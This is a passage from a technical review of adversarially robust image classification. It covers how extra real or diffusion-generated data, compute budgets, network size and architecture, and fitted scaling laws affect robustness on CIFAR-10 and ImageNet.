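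Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, gave a theoretical reason for the shortage. They studied a toy problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, in which each example is a list of d numbers:

x = yθ* + σz

The vector θ* separates the classes, and its entries have a typical size of 1. The vector z is random noise whose scale σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4). A simple learner averages yx over its n training examples to get a vector w, then classifies a new x by the sign of w · x.

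One example is enough for 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs, because the noise in different coordinates mostly cancels out and leaves a score of about d in the right direction. An attacker doesn't have to rely on chance. By moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of w, the attacker lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of w. After one example those entries are mostly noise of size σ, so the score falls by about εσd. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise to σ/√n, and the classifier survives the attack if

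εσd/√n < d, which means n > ε²σ², or about ε²√d

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this is close to the best any learner can do. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm does little better than guessing under attack.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55, but this does not predict how many images CIFAR-10 needs, because the constants are unknown and the model is simple. How much extra data is needed also depends on the type of data. In a second toy problem, where every input value is +1 or −1, linear classifiers again needed many more examples, but a classifier that first rounded each value to the nearer of the two did not. This may be why robust training works much better on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white.

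The CIFAR-10 results in the same paper do look like the effect of too little data. Under attack, the network classified almost every training image correctly but only 47% of test images, compared with 87% of unaltered test images. However, more data doesn't always close the gap between robust and ordinary networks. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that extra examples can widen it.

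The extra images don't need human labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into one part for accuracy on unaltered images and another for how stable the prediction is when an attacker changes the image. Only the accuracy part depends on labels. TRADES divides its loss in the same way, and its stability term needs no label.

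Rice and colleagues saw the benefit when they added 500,000 web images labelled by an ordinary classifier. The robust accuracy of their ResNet-18's best checkpoint rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. This was the only large improvement over early stopping that they found. The images came from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, which its owners later withdrew because it contained offensive material.

### Images from a generator

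Rebuffi and colleagues at DeepMind looked for a replacement that used no outside data. They took generative models trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, generated a million images from each, and mixed these with the real ones. The same six researchers extended the work in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021).

Among the generators in the table below, DDPM is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until an image remains. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 were trained to fool a second network that tells real images from fake ones, and VDVAE is a variational autoencoder. The crudest generator fits a bell curve to the pixels of each class, which gives extremely blurry pictures. FID compares the feature statistics of generated and real images inside a standard image-recognition network, and a lower FID means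 a closer match. The accuracies are for a WideResNet-28-10 under AutoAttack and one further attack, with the best mix of real and generated images in each case.

| Source of the million extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4% |
| Bell curve for each class | 117.6 | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 58.2% |
| DDPM | 3.2 | 60.7% |

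Even the blurry images helped by about a point. FID mostly ranks the generators in the right order but puts StyleGAN2 ahead of DDPM. Gowal and colleagues attribute this exception to the greater variety of DDPM's images. They checked whether each generated image was closest to a real training image, a real test image or another generated image. An ideal generator's images would split evenly among the three, and DDPM came nearest to this. For BigGAN, 70% of the images were closest to another BigGAN image, which suggests that they were either too alike or too far from real photographs.

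A generator trained on 50,000 images has no outside information to add, but Rebuffi and colleagues argue that its images can produce gains this large because they fill in the space between the real ones more densely than cropping or pasting can. With DDPM images, their network also stopped overfitting, even without weight averaging.

Gowal and colleagues generated 100 million DDPM images and trained for the equivalent of 2,000 epochs. The WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.4% robust accuracy and the WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.1%, compared with 57.1% for the WideResNet-70-16 trained on real images alone.

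### How many images, and how many epochs

Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM, but otherwise kept almost the same recipe of ten-step TRADES with weight averaging. They fixed each epoch at 50,000 images, however many generated images were available. In a typical run, 15,000 of these were real and 35,000 were generated.

This makes it possible to separate the effect of fresh images from that of more training. In the next table, every run lasts 400 epochs, so D is always 20 million. The last column is the average number of times each generated image appeared, calculated from the 14 million generated examples in a run.

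| Generated images | Best epoch | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last epoch | Uses per generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% | – |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% | 140 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% | 70 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% | 28 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.4% | 63.5% | 14 |
| 5 million | 395 | 64.1% | 64.1% | 2.8 |
| 20 million | 399 | 64.3% | 64.2% | under 1 |
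| 50 million | 395 | 64.5% | 64.5% | under 1 |

Without generated images, robust test accuracy fell nine points between the best and the last epoch, ending nearly 60 points below robust training accuracy. With 500,000 generated images, this drop disappeared. As the generated set grew, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose, because the network could no longer memorise its training data.

Robust accuracy levels off after about a million generated images. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the network, but part of the reason is that a 400-epoch run is too short to use the largest sets. Such a run never used most of the images in the 50-million set, and it missed at least 30% of those in the 20-million set. Differences of a few tenths between the last rows of the table are also close to the variation between five repeated runs (standard deviation 0.12).

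Longer runs help once there are enough images. With 20 million generated images making up 80% of each epoch, the WideResNet-28-10 improved as follows.

| Epochs | Examples seen (D) | AutoAttack | Uses per generated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 million | 63.7% | 0.8 |
| 800 | 40 million | 65.7% | 1.6 |
| 1,200 | 60 million | 66.3% | 2.4 |
| 1,600 | 80 million | 67.1% | 3.2 |
| 2,000 | 100 million | 67.2% | 4.0 |
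| 2,400 | 120 million | 67.3% | 4.8 |

Robust accuracy rose 2.0 points from 400 to 800 epochs and 1.5 points from 800 to 1,600, but only 0.2 points from 1,600 to 2,400, which took 50% more compute. Reusing images doesn't explain the slowdown, since a 1,600-epoch run with 50 million images, each used 1.3 times on average, also reached only 67.2%. The network is more likely the limit. A larger one, WideResNet-70-16, reached 70.7% robust accuracy and 93.3% on unaltered images after 2,000 epochs on 50 million images, though each example takes about seven times the compute.

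Batch size also affects robust accuracy, without changing the number of FLOPs. With 5 million images, raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 increased robust accuracy from 63.9% to 65.5%, which complicates comparisons between runs with different batch sizes. The paper also reports both 64.1% and 65.2% for what appears to be the same run with a batch size of 512, so it seems wise to ignore differences of less than a point between its separate experiments.

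With a million generated images, the best training mix was 30% real images. With 5 million, 20% real was better than 30%, but only by 0.05 to 0.2 points. Rebuffi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that training on a million good generated images alone works better than training on the 50,000 real images alone.

### Labels, filters and poor images

A generated image needs a label, and there are two common ways to supply it. An unconditional generator produces images without being given a class, and an ordinary classifier then labels them. A class-conditional generator takes the class as an input, and that class serves as the label.

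Wang and colleagues got 63.4% robust accuracy with class-conditional images and 62.5% with unconditional images, which they labelled with a classifier that was right on 96% of real test images. Part of that gap comes from image quality, since the class-conditional images had a slightly lower FID (1.82 against 1.96). But class-conditional images with a clearly worse FID of 2.48 still gave 62.8%, so better labels or a better balance of content probably helped too. Labels don't have to be perfect to be useful, since Gowal and colleagues got 58.2% with a labeller that was right only 74% of the time, compared with 60.7% with one that was right 96% of the time.

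To make their million-image set, Wang and colleagues generated 5 million images, scored them with the classifier and kept the most confident 20% in each class. They did not filter the larger sets. The 400-epoch results cast doubt on the filter, because training on all 5 million images gave 64.1% and training on the filtered million gave 63.4%, though both sets took the same compute to generate. Filtering makes more sense for a weak generator, and Gowal and colleagues filtered images from BigGAN and VDVAE but not from DDPM.

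The number of denoising steps controls both image quality and generation time. The table is for class-conditional EDM, with 1 million images kept from 5 million candidates and 400 epochs of training. The last column gives the GPU time to generate all the candidates on Nvidia A100s.

| Sampling steps | FID | AutoAttack | GPU hours to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.5 | 57.8% | 10 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.8% | 21 |
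| 15 | 1.85 | 63.2% | 33 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.4% | 44 |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.0% | 88 |

Most of the gain comes from getting FID below about 2.5, and going past 20 steps makes the images slightly worse. Bartoldson and colleagues fit a formula linking FID to the loss, using images from five generator settings with FIDs from 35.5 down to 1.65, and tested it on two held-out settings.

Better generated images can greatly reduce the training needed. Wang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 to 63.4% robust accuracy with one million EDM images and 400 epochs. Gowal and colleagues needed 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs, five times the training compute, to reach the same accuracy with the same architecture.

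Poor images also limit what any amount of compute can achieve. More samples from a generator teach a network more about that generator's images, including their flaws. Gowal and colleagues showed this by training on generated images alone. A network trained on DDPM images reached 58.4% robust accuracy on real test images and 5.7 points more on unseen DDPM images. A network trained on BigGAN images reached only 43.3% on real images and 51.6 points more on unseen BigGAN images. It was already very robust on BigGAN's images, which are easier to classify, so sampling more of them couldn't close the gap. Mixing in real images reduces the damage, which is why BigGAN images still gave a small net gain in the earlier table.

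The generator's training data also matters. On Tiny-ImageNet, a million images from an EDM trained only on that dataset gave 23.4% robust accuracy, compared with 21.6% for a baseline without generated images. An EDM trained on all of ImageNet gave 31.3%, but its images carry information from more than a million photographs outside Tiny-ImageNet, so this result isn't directly comparable with the others.

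### What generating an image costs

Debenedetti and colleagues considered the compute for generating images negligible, and the timings that Wang and colleagues published make it possible to check that.

On four A100 GPUs, generating 5 million images with 20 steps took 10.9 hours, which is 31 milliseconds of GPU time per image. On the same GPUs, an epoch of ten-step TRADES on the WideResNet-28-10 took 3.45 minutes, or 17 milliseconds per image. Generating one image therefore takes about 1.9 times as long as training on it once. Training the WideResNet-70-16 takes 95 milliseconds per image, about three times as long as generating one.

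The same comparison in FLOPs is

generation cost per use = (sampling steps × passes per step × FLOPs per denoiser pass) / number of uses

EDM's sampler runs the denoising network about twice per step, so 20 steps need about 40 passes. During training, the GPUs ran at about 17 trillion FLOPs per second on the WideResNet-28-10 and 22 trillion on the larger WideResNet-70-16. If the denoiser ran at a similar speed, generating an image took 540 to 690 billion FLOPs, or about 14 to 17 billion per pass. Training on that image once takes 284 billion FLOPs with the WideResNet-28-10 and about 2,100 billion with the WideResNet-70-16.

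| Run by Wang and colleagues | Generating, GPU hours | Training, GPU hours | Generating as a share of training | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million kept from 5 million, 400 epochs | 44 | 92 | 47% | 63.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 20 million, 2,400 epochs | 175 | 552 | 32% | 67.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 50 million, 1,600 epochs | 437 | 368 | 119% | 67.2% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 50 million, 2,000 epochs | 437 | 2,648 | 16% | 70.7% |

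These totals assume the same epoch times for every batch size and leave out the time spent training the generator. Wang and colleagues downloaded a generator for CIFAR-10 but had to train their own for CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

For a single run, generating images takes a non-negligible amount of compute, and with a small network it can take more than the training. Reusing the images makes that share negligible. With ten-step TRADES, generation takes less than a tenth as much compute as training once each image has been used about 19 times for a WideResNet-28-10, or about 4 times for a WideResNet-70-16. Those uses can be spread over many runs. Bartoldson and colleagues generated about 490 million images for their fitted curves, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs if all their generators used about as much compute per step as EDM. That is around 2% of the more than 10²² FLOPs they used for training.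 Debenedetti and colleagues' 320 models could have shared one set in the same way. Someone who downloads a published set needs no compute for generation.

Weaker attacks make the problem worse, because they reduce the compute needed to train on an image but not the compute needed to generate one. With a two-step attack on the WideResNet-28-10, generating one image takes as much compute as training on an image 4.7 times, by the pass count. Cutting the attack from ten steps to two would let the modest run from the first section cover 24.5 million examples instead of 10 million on the same budget of 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Generating 14.5 million new images would take at least 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, nearly three times the whole budget, so the extra examples would have to come from repeats or from images that already exist.

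Training repeatedly on the same generated images is often good enough. In the 400-epoch runs, going from 5 million generated images to 50 million added 0.5 points. Generating the extra images would have taken about 390 GPU hours, more than four times the compute used for training. Another 400 epochs on existing images would take 92 GPU hours, and in the 20-million-image experiment they added 2 points. On this evidence, a small network needs roughly a million good images to avoid robust overfitting. After that, more epochs are a better use of compute than more images until the network stops improving. Larger networks can probably make use of more images, but Wang and colleagues didn't vary the number of images separately from the number of epochs for the WideResNet-70-16.

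Cutting sampling from 20 steps to 10 would probably lose more accuracy than the saved compute could recover. It would save 22 GPU hours in the million-image run, enough for almost 100 more epochs. Doubling that run to 800 epochs, with a larger batch, added 0.6 points, so 100 more epochs might add 0.2, while training on the coarser images loses 0.5.

### Learning from the generator's features

A diffusion model can also contribute to training through its internal features. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, add a little noise to each training image, pass it through a frozen diffusion model and read off the activations near the middle of the network. These are the target. A small extra network, which they discard after training, translates the classifier's own features for the attacked image into the same space, and the loss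 gains a term that rewards similarity:

L = L(adversarial training) − λ · cosine similarity(translated classifier features, diffusion features)

λ is set to 1.2. The diffusion features come from the clean image with noise added, and the classifier features come from the attacked image, so the term pushes the classifier to represent an attacked image the way the diffusion model represents the original.

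The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of 2×2-pixel patches.

| Generated images | Network | Epochs | Without the features | With the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 200 | 55.3% (84.6%) | 57.7% (89.2%) |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 400 | 63.4% (91.1%) | 64.1% (92.3%) |
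| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 67.3% (92.4%) | 67.9% (93.2%) |
| 20 million | ViT-B/2 | 500 | 66.4% (92.2%) | 67.7% (93.3%) |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 71.3% (94.4%) | 72.0% (95.1%) |

The results with the features are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.2 points for robust accuracy. Several baselines come from other papers, and Wang and colleagues' repeated runs suggest that their results also vary little between runs.

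The gains are modest but take very little compute. Reading the features adds one partial pass through the diffusion model to the 27 passes of ten-step TRADES, and Huang and colleagues measured 4% more training time on CIFAR-10. With a million generated images, the gain was 0.7 points, slightly more than Wang and colleagues had got from doubling the run to 800 epochs. With 20 million images, it was 0.55 points, while the last 400 epochs of the 2,400-epoch run had added about 0.1 points for 20% more compute. The overhead would be a larger share of training time with fewer attack steps, because the pass through the diffusion model would take just as long. Storing the features when generating the images would avoid most of the overhead but use disk space.

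Generated images provide some of the same benefit. For the WideResNets, the gain shrank from 2.4 points with no generated images to 0.7 with a million and 0.55 with 20 million. For the transformer, it fell from 1.3 points at 20 million to 0.7 at 50 million, though the 50-million run was also four times as long.

The target has to come from a model that learned to generate images. When Huang and colleagues instead trained the same kind of encoder to classify noisy images and used its features, robust accuracy fell to 62.6%, below the baseline of 63.4%. On ImageNet, they tried features from DINOv3, MAE and CLIP, and training collapsed within a few epochs with each. Features from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general text-to-image model not specifically trained on CIFAR-10, gave 63.6%, slightly above the baseline but half a point below the result with the CIFAR-10 diffusion model.

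## Model size and architecture

Once a network has enough images, its size limits how robust it can become. In Wang and colleagues' longest runs, the WideResNet-28-10 levelled off more than three points below the WideResNet-70-16, so some of the budget can also go to a larger network. Changing a network's design without changing its size takes less compute than enlarging it and sometimes helps as much.

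### Why robust classification needs more capacity

Mądry and colleagues argued geometrically that a robust classifier needs more capacity because it has to represent a more complicated boundary. An ordinary classifier only has to put each image on the correct side of the boundary, while a robust one has to do this for every point in a box around the image, with sides of length 2ε. They drew points that a straight line separates easily, then replaced each point with a square. The line now cut through some of the squares, and only a much more winding boundary could separate the classes.

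"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tests the effect of model size on MNIST by repeatedly doubling a convolutional network that starts with two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters. On CIFAR-10, it compares a ResNet with a version ten times as wide. The loss on attacked training images fell as capacity grew. But larger networks trained with one-step attacks still failed against PGD at large ε.

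Small networks trained with PGD on MNIST sometimes gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn to classify unaltered digits accurately. An attack can't change the answer of such a network, which is right 10% of the time when the ten classes are equally common. If a network is too small to represent the complex decision boundary that robustness requires, the attack can exploit predictions that vary with the image, so always giving the same label can produce a lower loss. Below some minimum network size, compute used for a strong attack is wasted.

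An earlier ImageNet study, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), tested networks from half to twice their normal size. Without adversarial training, robustness was highest at an intermediate size. With adversarial training, robustness kept rising up to the largest size, with some exceptions under multi-step attacks. The largest networks were almost as accurate under a one-step attack as on unaltered images, but this is weak evidence of robustness given the collapses seen in one-step training.

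### What each doubling adds

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) made the most systematic early measurements on CIFAR-10 in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained twelve WideResNets, with depths of 28 to 46 layers and widths of 10 to 20, using plain ten-step adversarial training. They used the same schedule for every network and kept the better of two runs, judged on held-out images. The table shows accuracy for five of the twelve under a mixture of attacks close to AutoAttack. The last four parameter counts are calculated from the layer sizes.

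| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 images only | With 500,000 web images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| WideResNet-46-10 | 66 million | 52.0% | 59.4% |
| WideResNet-28-20 | 146 million | 51.8% | 59.9% |
| WideResNet-46-15 | 147 million | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| WideResNet-46-20 | 262 million | 53.2% | 61.1% |

Between the smallest and largest networks, robust accuracy rose by an average of 0.9 points per doubling of parameters without the web images and 1.0 points with them. FLOPs per parameter are constant across WideResNets, so the gains per doubling of FLOPs are the same.

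Depth helped more than width. The WideResNet-46-15 and the WideResNet-28-20 have almost the same number of parameters and took about the same time to train, but the deeper WideResNet-46-15 scored 1.0 points higher without the web images and 0.7 higher with them. Ten runs of the smallest network had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, so these gaps are probably real. Smaller gaps in the grid may be noise, such as the WideResNet-34-15 scoring slightly below the narrower WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 images alone.

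Gowal and colleagues then combined TRADES, weight averaging, the smoother SiLU activation function, and a better mix of real and web images. These changes took under 20% more compute per image and raised the WideResNet-28-10 from 58.4% to 62.8%, as much as four doublings in size would have added. With the same improvements, the WideResNet-70-16 reached 65.9%, so each doubling in size still added about 1.1 points.

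The gains from depth were larger on ImageNet. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained ResNets with 152 to 638 layers on attacked images, using 30 PGD steps at ε = 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet limit. They tested with 2,000 steps of PGD aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which is an easier test than AutoAttack because the attacker must produce one particular wrong label.

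| Network | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 42.2% | 62.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 43.8% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-338 | 44.6% | 65.4% |
| ResNet-518 | 46.2% | 66.7% |
| ResNet-638 | 46.7% | 67.2% |

This is about 2.2 points of robust accuracy per doubling of depth, with no sign of slowing. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points with adversarial training but only 0.5 with ordinary training. Xie and Yuille didn't report parameters or FLOPs, but both grow roughly in proportion to depth in a ResNet.

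They also found a change that helped more than doubling the depth, without extra compute. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, normally uses statistics from the current batch during training and stored averages at test time. Using the stored averages for the last ten epochs of training raised the ResNet-152 from 39.2% to 42.2%.

### A larger network or more attack steps

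Both studies also varied the number of attack steps K, so they allow a rough estimate of whether a larger network can make up for a weaker attack.

In Gowal and colleagues' 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, cutting the number of attack steps K from ten to two lowered the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 50.8% to 47.8%, and from 58.4% to 53.9% when web images were added to the training data. By the 2K + 3 count, the cut reduces compute by a factor of 3.3, which is enough to double the model's size 1.7 times. At about one point per doubling, the larger network would recover 1.5 to 1.7 of the 3.1 or 4.5 points lost.

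But the two-step attack in that experiment was probably poor. It took steps of 5/255 from a random start, close to the setting that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found too weak. With a better two-step attack, they lost only 1.6 points compared with ten steps, about what the larger network would recover. Whether the trade is worthwhile on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on how well the two-step attack is tuned.

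Xie and Yuille's ImageNet results also suggest that extra attack steps and extra depth improve robust accuracy by about the same amount for the same compute. Training the ResNet-152 with 10 steps instead of 30 lowered its robust accuracy by 3.0 points and would cut compute by a factor of 2.7. Using the saved compute for depth would allow a network of about 415 layers, which should add 3.1 points.

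These estimates assume that a larger network helps as much under a weak training attack as under a strong one, which neither study tested. The ImageNet estimate also comes from a very large ε, where extra attack steps should matter most, so the case for a larger network should be stronger at the usual 4/255.

### Better WideResNets at the same size

Researchers can also change how a network uses its parameters. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) held the parameter count and training method roughly constant and changed four parts of the design. They started from a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters, trained on ImageNet with a fast adversarial method. They added each change to the previous ones and measured accuracy under ten-step PGD at ε = 4/255.

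| Change | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 30.6% | – |
| Deeper and narrower stages | 33.9% | 3.3 |
| Gentler shrinking of the image in the first layers | 34.9% | 1.0 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which reweight the channels | 36.4% | 1.5 |
| SiLU activation instead of ReLU | 39.7% | 3.2 |

For the first change, they trained many randomly shaped networks and compared their ratios of width to depth. They divided the number of channels in each stage by its number of blocks and averaged this over all stages except the last. The most robust networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, compared with 32 for the standard ResNet-50 and about 9 for the modified version. This agrees with the 2020 CIFAR-10 grid, in which deeper networks beat wider ones of the same size.

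Together, the changes added a similar 9 points when Peng and colleagues trained from scratch on ImageNet with multi-step attacks. The modified ResNet-50 reached 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.0% for the original and 42.0% for a plain WideResNet-101-2 with 127 million parameters.

On CIFAR-10 with a million generated images, the modified WideResNet-28-10 reached 65.1%, matching the 65.0% of a plain WideResNet-70-16 with seven times the parameters. Part of the modified network's gain may come from a weak baseline. The plain WideResNet-28-10 in the same study reached only 61.7%, while Wang and colleagues got 63.4% with the same number of images and epochs. Against their figure, the gain is 1.7 points instead of 3.4. With 50 million generated images, modifying the WideResNet-70-16 added just 0.4 points, from 70.7% to 71.1%.

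Networks with the same number of parameters can also differ in compute. The modified ResNet-50 has a single block in its last stage and more blocks in the earlier ones, where the feature maps are larger and each parameter therefore uses more FLOPs. Peng and colleagues matched their networks by parameters, so the modified ones probably take somewhat more compute to train, and their gains would be smaller at equal FLOPs.

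### Vision transformers

WideResNets held the CIFAR-10 record for years, while transformers did better on ImageNet. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) suspected that transformers trailed on the smaller datasets only because they had too little data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, they trained two standard transformers, ViT-B/2 and the larger ViT-L/2, on the 50 million generated images that Wang and colleagues had released.

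They kept the WideResNet-70-16 run's ten-step TRADES attack, 2,000 epochs, batch size and 80:20 mix of generated and real images. They replaced the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, with Lion, reduced the TRADES weight β from 5 to 3, smoothed the training labels more heavily, and used the last checkpoint instead of the one that performed best on held-out images.

The table gives their results, along with the training FLOPs calculated from 27 passes per image.

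| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Training FLOPs | AutoAttack | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 70.7% | 93.3% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 71.3% | 94.4% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 72.2% | 94.8% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 72.5% | 94.9% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 75.0% | 95.8% |

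ViT-B/2 has a third of the WideResNet's parameters but uses more than half as much compute. It applies nearly all its parameters to each of an image's 256 patches, so it uses about 510 FLOPs per parameter, compared with 290 for a WideResNet. Comparing the two families by parameters therefore understates the transformers' relative compute. For example, Wu and colleagues note that the 10,000-epoch ViT-L/2 used fewer parameters and older generated images than Bartoldson and colleagues' best model and still beat its 73.7%. Both networks trained on 500 million examples, but the transformer took about 1.5 times the FLOPs.

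At 2,000 epochs, the ViT-B/2 was slightly more robust than the WideResNet-70-16 and used 44% less compute, but its lead in robustness depends partly on tuning. With the β of 5 and the light label smoothing that Wang and colleagues used for WideResNets, the ViT-B/2 reached 71.1%, the same as Peng and colleagues' modified WideResNet-70-16. Wu and colleagues also compared values of β on the test set, which favours whichever value they picked.

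The optimiser doesn't explain the result, since switching a WideResNet-28-10 to Lion only changed its robust accuracy from 67.3% to 67.4%. The ViT-B/2 reached only 75.1% accuracy on unaltered images when trained with stochastic gradient descent instead of Lion.

The transformers' success depends on the generated images. In 1,000-epoch runs, a ViT-B/2 trained only on real CIFAR-10 images reached 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 73.8% when generated images made up 90% of its training data. Consistent with this, *SORA* reports that small transformers trained with fast attacks generally did worse than ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of medical images. But they were less prone to catastrophic overfitting, so transformers may suit weak attacks better when there is enough data. Larger transformers need even more data.

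### The compute for using the network

Every prediction takes a forward pass through the whole network, so a larger network takes more compute each time someone uses it. More epochs, more images and more attack steps add compute only during training. If a network classifies U images after ten-step TRADES training, the total is

FLOPs = c × N × (27D + U)

Running the trained network on 27 images takes as much compute as training it on one example. After a training run of 100 million examples, using the network therefore takes as much compute as training did once it has processed 2.7 billion images. With a two-step attack, training takes only 11 passes per example, so the two are equal at 1.1 billion images.

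The best network size for a training budget may therefore be too large if the network will be used heavily. In Wu and colleagues' results, a ViT-B/2 trained for 6,000 epochs took 16% fewer training FLOPs than a ViT-L/2 trained for 2,000 and was slightly more robust, and it uses less than a third of the compute per prediction. Even where the larger network is slightly more robust at the same training compute, it may be better to train the smaller one for longer or with a stronger attack. Limits on memory or response time can also rule out the larger network.

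Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) also note in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* that more training data adds nothing to the compute for each prediction, but they found that robustness was more strongly associated with model size. They tested 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that each attack caused a model to get wrong. This rate was 3.2 points lower for a tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for a tenfold increase in model size. Larger models tended to have more training data, and when they fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to 0.5 points while the effect of size fell only to 12.5.

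These numbers aren't enough to determine how to split a budget for adversarial training. Most of the 36 models had ordinary training, and the attacks were black-box, meaning they didn't use a model's gradients. They included colour shifts, geometric patterns laid over the image, and artistic renderings, with no limit ε on the size of the change. The models also differed in architecture, training objective and data quality, so the fit can't separate their effects from the effect of size. Measuring the split requires adversarial training runs that vary N and D while holding the attack and the recipe fixed.

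## Fitting the best split of model size and data on CIFAR-10

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues ran a grid of this kind, training WideResNets of eight sizes on up to five amounts of generated CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted formulas that give the best network size and number of examples for any training budget. They took the method from language model research, where the 2022 Chinchilla study had found that a model and its training text should grow at about the same rate.

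### The training runs

The eight networks ranged from 6 million parameters (WideResNet-28-4) to 316 million (WideResNet-82-16). The images came from seven generator settings. Five used EDM, the diffusion model behind Wang and colleagues' earlier record, with 5 to 20 sampling steps. The sixth used PFGM++, a related generator, and the seventh used discriminator guidance, which steers a diffusion model with a second network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. FID ranged from 35.5 for five-step EDM to 1.65 for discriminator guidance.

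Bartoldson and colleagues made 100 million images with each of four settings and 30 million with each of the other three. They trained each network separately on 5, 10 and 30 million images from every setting, and also on 70 and 100 million from the four larger sets, for a total of 232 combinations. Each run went through its images once, except that jobs restarted after a 12-hour time limit repeated a few. A separate check found that this repetition made no notable difference. The runs used no real images.

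Every run used ten attack steps of size 2/255 and the TRADES loss with a weight of 5. The grid therefore measures how to divide compute between the network and the images, but not the effect of a weaker attack.

The quantity they fitted is the TRADES loss on the test set, after a 40-step PGD attack. It combines errors on unaltered images with errors under attack, so the split that minimizes it need not be exactly the one that maximizes robust accuracy. The two track each other closely, though. In the runs on the discriminator-guidance images, a straight line explains 98% of the variation in accuracy:

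robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

This is accuracy under 40-step PGD, not AutoAttack.

### The lowest loss at each budget

The simplest of the three fits by Bartoldson and colleagues needs no formula for the loss. For each generator, they found the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of training FLOPs and recorded that run's network size and number of images. They kept only the budgets at which more compute had lowered the loss, then fitted straight lines on logarithmic scales. For PFGM++ images, the best network size grew as FLOPs^0.56 and the best number of images as FLOPs^0.43. With ten times the compute, the network should be 3.6 times as large and train on 2.7 times as many images.

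The best split changed when the images were poor. With images from five-step EDM, the exponents were 0.73 for network size and 0.27 for the number of images, so a budget ten times as large should be spent on a network 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images.

The grid probably biases this fit towards large networks. No run used more than 100 million images, so only runs with networks of at least 256 million parameters could reach 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. At the largest budgets, the grid therefore had no smaller networks trained on more images for comparison.

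### A formula for the loss

The parametric fit gets around this by assuming a shape for the loss:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

The first term is the loss that a larger network would remove, and the second is the loss that more images would remove. E′ is the irreducible loss. (In this formula, α and β are exponents, unrelated to the attack's step size and the TRADES weight.) Two of the constants depend on image quality:

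E′ = E × (1 + FID)^η

B′ = B × (1 + FID)^ζ

Bartoldson and colleagues write ε for η, which elsewhere means the perturbation limit. They first fitted A, B, E, α and β to the 40 runs on the discriminator-guidance images, which were the best. To avoid getting stuck in a poor solution, they restarted the fitting from 3,125 combinations of starting values. Then they held those five constants fixed and fitted η and ζ to the runs on three sets of EDM images, with FIDs from 1.82 to 6.79. The result was

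A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, η = 0.16, ζ = −0.28

The curves also matched the runs on two sets of images not used for fitting, with FIDs of 1.76 and 14.26. They fit poorly when the data included the worst images, which had an FID of 35.5.

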